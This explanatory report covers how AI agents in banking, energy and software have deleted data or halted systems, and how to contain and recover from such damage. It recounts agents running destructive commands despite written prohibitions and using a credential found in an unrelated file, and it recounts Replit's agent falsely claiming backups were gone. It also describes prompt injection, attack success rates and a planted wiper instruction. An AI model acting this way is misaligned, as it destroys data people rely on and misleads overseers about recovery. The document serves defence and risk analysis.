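# AI agents in banking and energy: how they can delete records or halt core systems, and how to contain and recover from it

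## AI agents, write access and core systems

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human involvement. Banks and energy companies are starting to connect agents to their core systems, and security agencies have begun to warn about the consequences. China's national cyber emergency centre, the National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team (CNCERT), issued one of the bluntest warnings on 10 March 2026, about OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own machines and instruct in ordinary language. China Daily (2026) reported that downloads were surging and that the major Chinese cloud platforms offered one-click installation. OpenClaw needs wide privileges: access to the machine's files, the ability to call outside services, and permission to install extensions.

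CNCERT named four risks of OpenClaw, which CGTN and The Hacker News both reported. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user, which can give the attacker the machine's secret keys. The agent can also misread a command and delete critical data, from emails to core production information. Its extensions, called skills, can contain malicious code that steals keys or opens a back door. Attackers can also use publicly known flaws in OpenClaw to take over the system.

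Mistaken deletion can happen without an attacker. An agent is *faulty* if it does damage while pursuing the task its operator gave it, and *compromised* if an attacker directs its actions. The other three risks are ways an agent can become compromised.

CNCERT warned that the finance and energy sectors could face leaks of business data, trade secrets and code, and the "complete paralysis of entire business systems", in The Hacker News's translation. CGTN's milder version says attacks could disrupt entire operational systems. Both versions attribute the stoppage to attacks, not misread commands, and neither cites a case at a bank or an energy company. Accidental deletion had already been reported, though among individual users. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), describes OpenClaw deleting emails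 and hard-drive data. *OpenClaw*, by Thailand's cyber response team ThaiCERT, recounts that an AI security employee at Meta could not stop the agent from deleting a large number of emails. In the same week as CNCERT's alert, China's internet finance association warned consumers and financial institutions against using OpenClaw, according to Caixin's *China Internet Finance Body Raises Alarm Over OpenClaw AI* (2026).

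CNCERT's advice was mostly about keeping attackers out. It told users to keep OpenClaw's management port (the network entrance for administering it) off the public internet, require identity checks, and avoid storing keys as plain text. It also told them to install skills only from trusted sources, turn off automatic skill updates, and apply security patches promptly. Its advice to run OpenClaw in a container, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach, and to keep full logs of its operations would also help against a faulty agent. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that follow-up guidelines on 22 March told individual users not to run it with administrator privileges or on everyday work computers. Neither CGTN nor The Hacker News lists backups among the recommendations, which is a large gap because CNCERT had itself warned of irreversible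 deletions.

### How an agent changes a system

Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its foreign partners describes an agent as a language model combined with tools, outside data, memory and a way of planning. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) lists web browsers, programs that run code, and connections to other software as typical tools.

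These parts work in a loop. An ordinary program gives the model the task and a description of each tool. The model responds with a *tool call*, which names a tool and supplies the details it needs. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces the next step, and the loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or something stops it.

The model itself only produces text. The text has effects because the program passes it to a system that carries it out:

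- With a database tool, the text may be the statement `DELETE FROM payments WHERE status = 'test'`, which removes every payment marked as a test. Without the condition at the end, the same statement removes every payment in the table.
- With a cloud tool, it may be a command to delete a storage volume, and the provider's software then removes the volume with whatever is on it.
- With a tool connected to industrial equipment, it may be a message that sets a value in a controller, and a circuit breaker opens.

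A database or cloud service normally checks whether the login has permission, but many industrial controllers do not. Modbus and some other widely used control protocols cannot verify who sent a command, so an agent that can reach such a controller over the network may not need a login. None of these systems usually checks whether the request makes sense. The law firm Reed Smith, summarising the same guidance, includes editing files and filling in forms among the things agents do, so an agent can also do damage through the screens that staff use, without a special connection.

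Where a system does check logins, what an agent can do depends largely on what its login permits. *Read access* lets an account see data. *Write access* lets it change or delete data, settings or equipment states. *Administrative access* lets it change the system itself, including who may do what. For example, an agent with read access to a gym's waiting list can see who is third in line. With write access, it can remove that person. With administrative access, it might delete the whole booking system, create new logins or switch off the backups.

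GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked classes for a customer of an Australian gym further ahead than the rules allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and could not reverse the removal. Little was at stake, but the agent had a legitimate task, a login with write access and no way to undo the change, which are the conditions that matter in a bank.

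### Lost, unavailable or wrong

Companies normally keep *production*, the live system that customers depend on, separate from *staging*, a copy for testing. Engineers lose some time to a bad deletion in staging, but one in production affects customers and can happen faster than anyone can intervene. Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that the coding agent Cursor wiped one company's database in nine seconds.

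The severity of the damage depends largely on what copies of the data exist. A *backup* is a separate copy of the data as it stood at one moment. A *change log* records every change to the database in order. Engineers can restore the backup and then reapply the logged changes up to a chosen moment, which is called *point-in-time recovery*.

The harm can take three forms. *Permanent loss* means that staff cannot recover the data by any available method. *Temporary unavailability* means that data or a service is inaccessible for a while and then comes back intact. *Silent corruption* means that the system keeps running on wrong data without anyone noticing.

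A single mistake can lead to any of them. Suppose a bank asks an agent to delete duplicate standing orders, the regular payments that customers schedule. At 2 pm the agent deletes 4,000 genuine orders because each matches another in amount and payee. The bank makes its backups at 2 am.

| Copies the bank keeps | When staff notice | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Backup and change log | Five minutes later | Staff rebuild the records as they stood just before 2 pm and copy the missing orders back. The orders are temporarily unavailable. |
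| Backup only | Five minutes later | Orders that existed at 2 am come back. Any that customers created that morning are permanently lost. |
| Neither | Five minutes later | All 4,000 are permanently lost, unless staff can reconstruct them from some other record, such as old statements. |
| Backups and change log, each kept for 30 days | Six weeks later | The data is silently corrupt for six weeks. By then every remaining copy contains the error, and the loss may be permanent. |

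Slow detection is easy to overlook, but it can leave a bank with good backups about as badly off as a bank with none.

Two targets help a company plan for recovery. Its *recovery point* is how much recent data it can tolerate losing, measured in time, and its *recovery time* is how long it can tolerate being down. A bank that makes one backup a day and keeps no change log can lose up to 24 hours of data, even if nobody chose that figure. That may be acceptable for a list of marketing contacts, but not for card payments.

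### Core banking systems and operational technology

The *core banking system* is the software that holds account balances and posts transactions to them. Its record of balances and postings is the ledger. Mobile apps, cash machines and card payments all depend on the core, so a working app can be useless while the core is down. Losing part of the ledger is worse than an outage, because the bank may no longer know what it owes to whom. Deloitte warns that once agents connect to core systems, wrongly set permissions could lead to unintended changes to documents, or to endless loops of tasks that are hard to detect and harder to undo. An agent without a login to the ledger can still affect it by altering a payment instruction before it reaches the core, which may then post the altered payment like any other.

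*Operational technology* (OT) means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as turbines, substations and pipelines. A backup can restore a controller's settings, but it cannot repair a turbine that bad settings have damaged or give customers back the hours they spent without power. Energy companies also run ordinary office systems for billing, trading and planning, and an agent with access to those does not necessarily have access to OT. In March 2026, a Chinese national industrial security centre warned that attackers who took over OpenClaw could cause a loss of control of industrial control systems, according to a translated news item from GMT8 Press (2026). The warning was not tied to an actual incident.

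### What agents do in the two sectors today

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 203 financial technology firms and 149 traditional institutions. It found that 52% of the technology firms and 45% of the traditional institutions were adopting agents, but only 23% of the technology firms had gone beyond pilots. The figures do not distinguish firms whose agents only search documents from those whose agents move money.

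The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, reports in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that banks use AI of all kinds mainly in operations and risk management, and are more cautious about using it for core financial decisions in customer-facing business. Firms already use agents for fraud detection and customer service, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). These categories don't show whether an agent can freeze an account or only flag it.

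The US bank BNY had 134 "digital employees" working alongside about 48,100 people in February 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026). Some of them look for flaws in the bank's code. They have their own logins and can write a patch and submit it to a manager for approval, according to HR Grapevine (2025). Others correct payment details and pass them to a person for review. Microsoft reports that checks which once took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds. Both kinds of agent have restricted write access, because they prepare a change and a person releases it. If an agent's account also has permission to release changes, the agent could skip the approval step.

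The British bank Starling has described a planned tool that is closer to having direct write access. Its chief information officer said in December 2025 that customers would soon be able to ask for a budget and have the tool set up the standing orders automatically, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). NatWest was testing agents that investigate and analyse complaints, according to the same article, which as described is read access.

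Agents may also gain write access outside formal projects. McKinsey's *Banking and AI* observes that bank agents increasingly inherit the access rights of the people they work with, so an agent assisting someone with write access may get it too, without anyone deciding that it should. By October 2026, US banks had detected unvetted agents accessing customer accounts (Hale, 2026, *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*).

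In energy, the best-described agents read and advise. The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, uses several to review outage requests. An outage here usually means a planned one, in which an owner asks to take a power plant or a line out of service. As reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, the operator receives more than 700 new requests a day. One agent analyses over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, another answers questions about procedures, and another monitors critical outages and raises alerts. Human reviewers make the final decision. This account comes from an article by the supplier's senior vice president, Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Khuhro does not state whether the agents' logins could also change the outage records.

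Khuhro also describes a design from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in which agents call power-flow solvers, programs that calculate how electricity would move through the grid. An agent can use them to test a recommended action in simulation without carrying it out. The Electric Power Research Institute's plan for future control rooms extends AI to dispatching power plants and switching equipment, which is where write access to OT would begin. The plan keeps a human in the loop and preserves manual control.

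Utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, neither of which requires write access to equipment. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US energy department is funding tools to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert says that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Without such records, a utility would struggle to find a silent error, let alone reverse it.

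### Confirmed cases

A single news search found no confirmed case of an AI agent permanently deleting a bank's core ledger. This is weak evidence that none exists, particularly as banks have reasons to keep such an event quiet. The search did not cover whether agents have halted energy systems.

A different kind of failure occurred in November 2026, when Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all suffered outages within a week. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reported that a spokesperson for US Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to botched security patches. AI models were finding software flaws faster than staff could safely fix them. Bank of America alone had hired 1,000 contractors to work on the fixes alongside 3,000 of its own staff. According to Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, the bank's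 chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also attributed the glitches to AI-related patching and said that customers' money was safe.

According to these accounts, the AI found the flaws and people installed the fixes, so the outages are not examples of an agent halting a bank, but they do show how a rushed change to production can interrupt service when the approver lacks the right information. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the approver sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch will affect. A manager approving an agent's patch at BNY or elsewhere could have the same problem.

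## How coding agents have deleted production data

A *coding agent* is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands, often with the developer's own logins. Coding agents caused the best-documented deletions so far, all at software and cloud companies. Banks already use agents for similar work. BNY, for example, uses them to write patches. Much of the evidence about these deletions comes from people who lost data or from companies whose products deleted it, and both had reasons to shift blame.

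### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Replit is a service that builds applications from instructions in ordinary language and hosts them. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, spent nine days using Replit's agent to build an application for members. He declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody could change the software. A rules file in the project also required the agent to show every proposed change and wait for permission.

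The incident began when the database appeared to be empty. heise's *Artificial intelligence*, which drew on Lemkin's screenshots, reports that the agent then ran `npm run db:push` without asking. A command with this name usually changes a database's structure to match the application's code, and it can remove existing tables. Replit used a single database for previews, testing and production at the time, so the agent could reach the live data with the access it had for testing. By SaaStr's count, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. heise adds that the data was real but the application was a demo.

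The agent then falsely told Lemkin that there were no automatic backups and that Replit's rollback function could not help because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post saying that the rollback worked. The Stack (2025) quoted Replit's documentation, which stated that a rollback includes database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to that documentation, so it may have been guessing. If Lemkin had accepted its answer, he would have lost the data permanently.

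Lemkin called this lying, and the agent wrote that it had "panicked". Neither word is good evidence of the cause. A language model asked to explain an action produces a plausible explanation that may not match what led to the action, so the record of commands is more reliable.

Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit also began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

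### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour interruption to a system that shows customers what they are spending. The Financial Times first reported it in *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026). Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes. A senior employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, but the article does not describe the issue.

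Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings on which the system ran. That can be a sensible way to repair a test environment, because nobody depends on it. Kiro could do this with the access it already had. Employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers involved had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

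Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 geographic regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon had told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

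Amazon and the Financial Times's sources disagree more about blame than about events. Amazon does not deny in its rebuttal that Kiro chose to delete the environment, and the sources agree that Kiro had wide access. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but that doesn't show that a person would have chosen to. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

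Amazon employees also told the newspaper that another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon first replied that this incident had not affected a customer-facing service, and then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

Neither account mentions backups or lost data, or explains how Amazon restored the service. On the available evidence, the harm was a temporary outage. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

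### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of 26 February 2026, its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using the coding agent Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. He had put that website under the same Terraform setup as the DataTalks.Club site to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, against the agent's advice. Terraform builds cloud systems from a written description. It keeps a *state file* listing the real servers, networks and databases it manages, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes what is on the list.

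Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, traces the accident to a new laptop. The state file was still on the old one, and the deletion followed in four steps:

1. Without the file, Terraform treated the existing systems as if they did not exist and began building them again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it, but some duplicates already existed.
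2. Grigorev asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he adds that he had told it not to touch production and to show him the list first.
3. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old state file to the new laptop in an archive. The agent unpacked it over the current file, so Terraform's list now named the production systems. Grigorev did not notice.
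4. Some duplicates proved hard to delete one at a time. The agent proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner method, and Grigorev let it go ahead.

The agent was using Grigorev's own AWS access, with its permission prompts turned off. The command deleted the database and the network and servers around it. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Deleting it also deleted the automated nightly backups, which Grigorev had not expected.

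Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to the bill. Support staff then found a snapshot, a saved copy of the database, that was not visible in Grigorev's account. They restored the database 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

Grigorev takes the blame, and this is the weakest of the four cases as evidence of an agent acting alone. It is more useful as evidence about approval, because Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, knew exactly what the command did but not which systems it would now affect.

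### PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor wiped the production database of PocketOS in nine seconds. PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, published the fullest account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, which is roughly a disk in the cloud.

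To do so, the agent looked for a token, which software uses like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent used it to send a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Railway carried out the request immediately, although the same deletion could be undone for 48 hours if made through its website.

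The volume held the production database. Railway kept the database's backups on the same volume, so Crane lost access to those as well, and the newest other copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

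Crane wrote this account more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. Reports of a lasting loss reflect what was known then. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, still lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

Railway recovered the deleted data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April confirming this and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the customer is "back up with all their data". Both statements come from the parties involved, but Crane had just attacked Railway in public and had little reason to protect it. The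 recent data was therefore unavailable for about three days but not permanently lost.

Crane and Railway still disagree about whether tokens could be restricted. Crane says every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab says narrower ones were available, but that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. In both accounts, a token for managing web addresses could delete a company's database.

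### Faults in the four incidents

Three of the five faults in the table appear in more than one incident, and the other two appear in one each.

| Fault | Replit | Kiro | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating deletion as a repair | Partly: it overwrote a database that looked empty | Yes | Yes: it replaced a selective clean-up with a total one | Yes |
| Confusing production with staging or duplicates | One database served as both | Not reported | Yes, after the state file changed | Yes |
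| Using a credential meant for something else | No | No, but the engineer's permissions were too broad | No, it used the owner's access | Yes |
| Ignoring a written prohibition | Yes | Not reported | Partly: the owner let the final command run | Yes |
| Misreporting afterwards | Yes | Not reported | No | No |

Deleting a faulty system and rebuilding it is an attractive repair because it often removes the fault without anyone having to find the cause. Developers do this all the time with test systems. It is only safe if someone can recreate whatever was deleted, which is usually possible for software that can be reinstalled from its source but not for a database of reservations.

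The agents' judgement only partly explains why they confused production with staging. At Replit, the agent had no separate production database to recognise. At DataTalks.Club, a change to the state file made a previously safe command disastrous. The PocketOS agent did have separate environments to tell apart, but it later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Abdelwahab observes that a person knows the difference between production and staging even when Railway's interface treats them the same, but that an agent often does not.

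In all four incidents, the agent used access broad enough to damage production. The agents at Replit, Amazon and DataTalks.Club had that access from the start. Only the PocketOS agent searched for a credential, so forbidding such searches would have prevented at most one of the four incidents.

Some of the written prohibitions applied more clearly than others. Lemkin's covered every change, and SaaStr says he repeated his instructions eleven times in capital letters. The rule that the PocketOS agent later quoted banned destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the deletion violated the rule's purpose but arguably not its wording. Crane also cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands.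 A written rule is text that the model takes into account when it produces the next command, so it cannot block that command as a missing permission can.

Of the four incidents, only Replit's is known to have involved misreporting. The agent gave false information about the backups, and Lemkin says it had earlier invented data and test results. The agents at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS acknowledged the deletion when their owners asked. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes an experiment with small models and nine database systems. At least 4% of the reports agents wrote after causing damage missed or denied the change. Even a low rate matters, because staff who rely on the agent's report may look for the wrong problem or give up on a recovery that would have worked.

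### Whether an unreachable copy saved the data

Kaya and colleagues also reviewed the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents and concluded that in each case "the data was saved by a layer the agent could not reach". The three cases support this claim to different degrees.

The DataTalks.Club incident supports this best. The agent could see the same AWS resources as Grigorev, and neither could see the surviving snapshot until AWS staff restored it.

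The PocketOS incident supports this fairly well, since Railway restored the data from a copy that Crane could not restore. Railway keeps what it calls disaster backups at another site, whether or not the customer has set up any. Abdelwahab does not say outright that the recovered data came from them. He also writes that the deletion made the ordinary backups "look unavailable", so some of those may have survived too.

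The Replit case supports only the weaker claim that the data survived in a copy the agent did not reach. Lemkin restored the data with a function available to him as a user. The agent said it had destroyed the stored versions. It had not, but none of the accounts establishes whether it could have. The claim does not apply to Kiro, because no data loss was reported. A backup hidden from the agent would have done little to shorten an interruption caused by a missing environment.

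Three publicised recoveries also can't show how often providers keep such copies. Grigorev did not know that AWS had kept one, and Crane waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible. Both depended on the provider's staff and on a copy outside their own recovery plans. A bank that must restore payments within two hours could miss that target by a day even if it recovered every record this way.

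### How often tests produce such behaviour

Incidents show that agents can delete production data, but not how often, because nobody publishes the number of tasks that went well. Researchers can count both deletions and successful tasks in a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks.

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, gave 13 models 716 tasks in realistic software projects. Each project ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where commands had real effects but could not damage anything outside. The agent received an ordinary request and could edit files and run commands until it finished, failed or reached a limit on the number of steps. The tasks contained one of three hazards:

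- **Hidden instructions (289 tasks).** A file or a tool's output contained malicious instructions, so the test was whether an attacker could compromise the agent.
- **Risky shortcuts (186 tasks).** There was no attacker, but the agent could choose between a safe method and a dangerous one, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do.
- **Warnings in the project (241 tasks).** The request sounded reasonable, but a comment, setting or instruction file showed that carrying it out directly would be unsafe.

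Software rules checked each run for dangerous commands and harmful changes. A language model then looked for harm the rules had missed, and could add violations but not remove any.

Every model acted harmfully in more than half of the runs that counted. The table shows the best and worst performers and GPT-5.4, the other proprietary model tested.

| Model | All tasks | Hidden instructions | Risky shortcuts | Warnings in the project |
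|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 64.0% | 60.6% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 84.3% | 75.9% | 91.9% |

The tasks with risky shortcuts most resemble the four incidents. Across all the models, 68.3% of runs on these tasks were harmful, compared with 70.1% on tasks with hidden instructions, so faulty agents did harm about as often as compromised ones. Even on tasks that contained warnings, 82.5% of runs were harmful. Hu and colleagues attributed 47.7% of the harmful runs to misunderstanding the task, the most common cause.

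Better models help but do not prevent all harm. Claude Opus 4.6, the safest model in SABER, deleted PocketOS's database. A newer model can also be more harmful than its predecessor. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed at fewer tasks than DeepSeek-V3 but had a higher harmful rate (79.6% against 72.4%). Hu and colleagues suggest that an agent that gets further with a task has more opportunities to do damage. In 9% of its harmful runs, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the risk only after the harm. Similarly, the PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken after it had deleted the volume.

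The result does not seem to depend on which program controls the loop between model and tools. Hu and colleagues repeated 100 of the tasks with three different programs, and the average harmful rate stayed between 67.8% and 70.5%.

DBA-Bench is closer to the work of a database administrator. It contains 106 faults in PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, and the agent tries to repair each database while it runs a simulated workload. The agent has to fix the fault or restore service, and it loses credit if it breaks a safety constraint. The benchmark's designers tested six general models and two specialised database agents in 848 runs. Kaya and colleagues note that each system had only one run per fault, which leaves more room for chance. An agent can also fail by leaving the fault in place without damaging anything, so a low pass rate would not mean that agents often cause damage.

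Neither benchmark measures how often deployed agents destroy data. SABER's figure differs from that rate partly because Hu and colleagues exclude runs in which the agent did no harm but failed or refused unnecessarily, so that a model cannot look safe by doing nothing. With those runs included, Claude Opus 4.6 acted harmfully in about 47% of runs, not 54.7%. SABER also counts leaking information and loosening file permissions as harm, and a run can count as harmful even if the model only recommends an unsafe action, so the deletion rate alone would be lower.

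The sandbox also lacked many of the controls that a bank would have, such as cloud permissions and company-wide security policies. A deployed agent subject to those controls should do less damage, but it may work for longer and across more systems than a test with a step limit allows. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, whose rates could be higher or lower.

The largest difference is that every SABER task contains a hazard, while most real tasks do not. Suppose one real task in 500 contains a comparable hazard, and the agent acts harmfully in half of those. One task in 1,000 would then go wrong, so an agent that handles 100 tasks a day would cause harm about once every ten days. The one-in-500 figure is invented. Neither benchmark measures the real rate, which depends on the company's systems and what it asks its agents to do.

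## How agents are hijacked and what changes when they are

The four incidents above happened without an attacker. Someone who takes control of an agent gets its tools and access, and can choose what to do with them. Attackers take control in four main ways: hiding instructions in something the agent reads, exploiting a flaw in its software, tampering with a plugin or update, and stealing the keys it logs in with.

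### Four ways to take control

An attacker can carry out prompt injection without access to the company's systems by placing text where the agent will read it, such as in an email, a web page or a shared document. In February 2026, researchers at the security company PromptArmor showed that injected text could make OpenClaw leak confidential data through a messaging app without the user clicking on anything, The Hacker News reported. In *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), AWS acknowledged a related weakness in both coding agents, which could run certain commands on a malicious file without asking a person to confirm them. Researchers found these problems, but criminals are now developing their own prompt-injection tools, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

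An attacker can also exploit a flaw in the program around the model, or a management interface that the owner has left open to the internet. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind Amazon Q's plugins. If a developer opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's settings could run automatically. According to the OECD's AI-generated summary, a flaw in OpenClaw called ClawJacked let malicious websites take over agents running on people's own computers. A model's resistance to prompt injection does not protect against such flaws, because the attack can bypass the model.

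A malicious plugin or update arrives through a channel the company already trusts. In the best-documented case, revealed by 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, a hacker tampered with the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer in July 2025. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the hacker claimed to have proposed a change to the assistant's public code on 13 July and received administrator credentials as a result. On 17 July, Amazon released version 1.84.0 of Q's extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. That version contained a planted instruction to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources.

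AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the tampering to an access token with inappropriate permissions in Amazon's build system. The attacker used the token to add malicious code, which Amazon's release process then automatically included in the extension. A syntax error stopped the code from running. The hacker says the defect was deliberate and that the aim was to see whether Amazon would admit to poor security. Amazon said the incident had affected no customer resources, and replaced the release with version 1.85.0. Its first statement mentioned only an attempted change, but the bulletin, updated on 25 July, confirms that the code went out with the extension. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, but this figure doesn't show how many had the malicious version.

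The Amazon case complicates the usual advice to install updates promptly. A bank that waited a week before installing each new version would probably have avoided 1.84.0, but the same delay would leave it exposed longer to flaws that attackers already know about.

An attacker with stolen credentials can log in as the agent and bypass the model. There appears to be no well-documented public case of this happening to a company's agent. The closest is the Amazon token, which belonged to the build system rather than to Q itself. However, The Hacker News reports that fake OpenClaw installers carried programs that steal information from the victim's computer, which could include the agent's keys.

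### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into an ordinary form field, such as the one for a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

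Language models have no equivalent separation. The program that runs an agent joins the operator's instructions, the tool descriptions and the customer's letter into one stream of text. The model processes this stream as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. A sentence in the letter can therefore influence the next tool call just as a sentence from the operator can.

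Developers can train a model to prioritize the operator's instructions, mark which text came from outside, or scan that text for signs of an attack. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but David C argues that they add a distinction between instructions and outside text that the model does not inherently make, and that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Blocking known phrases is particularly weak because an attacker can reword an instruction in many ways. David C advises limiting the damage with ordinary software controls, and reconsidering whether to use a language model at all where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

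### What current defences achieve

The newest models resist most known attacks, but attackers who adapt and keep trying still succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. About 3% succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the attackers were not running out of ideas. But they had an unusual advantage, because they could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger.

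Attacks from these competitions now serve as a test for newer models. The usual measure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for its predecessor. The two sets of attacks differed slightly, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Older or cheaper models are likely to be more vulnerable. In *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark that includes several such models, 19.6% of attack runs compromised the agent.

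Known attacks are a fairly easy test. Anthropic also used an automated attacker that had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios it was tested on and made 200 attempts at each. Even with Anthropic's injection detectors on, 12.8% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic describes this as a stress test that favours the attacker much more than real conditions do.

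When a safety filter flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. In Anthropic's run without detectors, attacks succeeded only when Opus 4.8 answered, and never on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging about Fable 5.1, but a bank that buys the product gets both models.

More attempts also helped the attackers in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). The most robust model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the maximum number of queries. An attacker who can write to a bank's complaints address can also try repeatedly, at almost no cost. Failed attempts may leave traces, such as tool calls that the database refused, so a bank that monitors these traces may notice the attack early.

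### How a compromised agent differs from a faulty one

A faulty agent and a compromised one may send exactly the same command. They differ in what leads up to it and what follows.

| | Faulty agent | Compromised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Whatever seems to be in the way of its task, such as the PocketOS storage volume | Whatever the attacker wants to destroy, such as evidence of a fraud |
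| Timing | While it is working on a task, often with someone waiting for the result | Potentially when staff are least able to respond, such as a holiday weekend |
| Treatment of backups | Deletes them by accident, if the same command or location covers them | May delete them first, or corrupt data slowly until every copy contains the errors |
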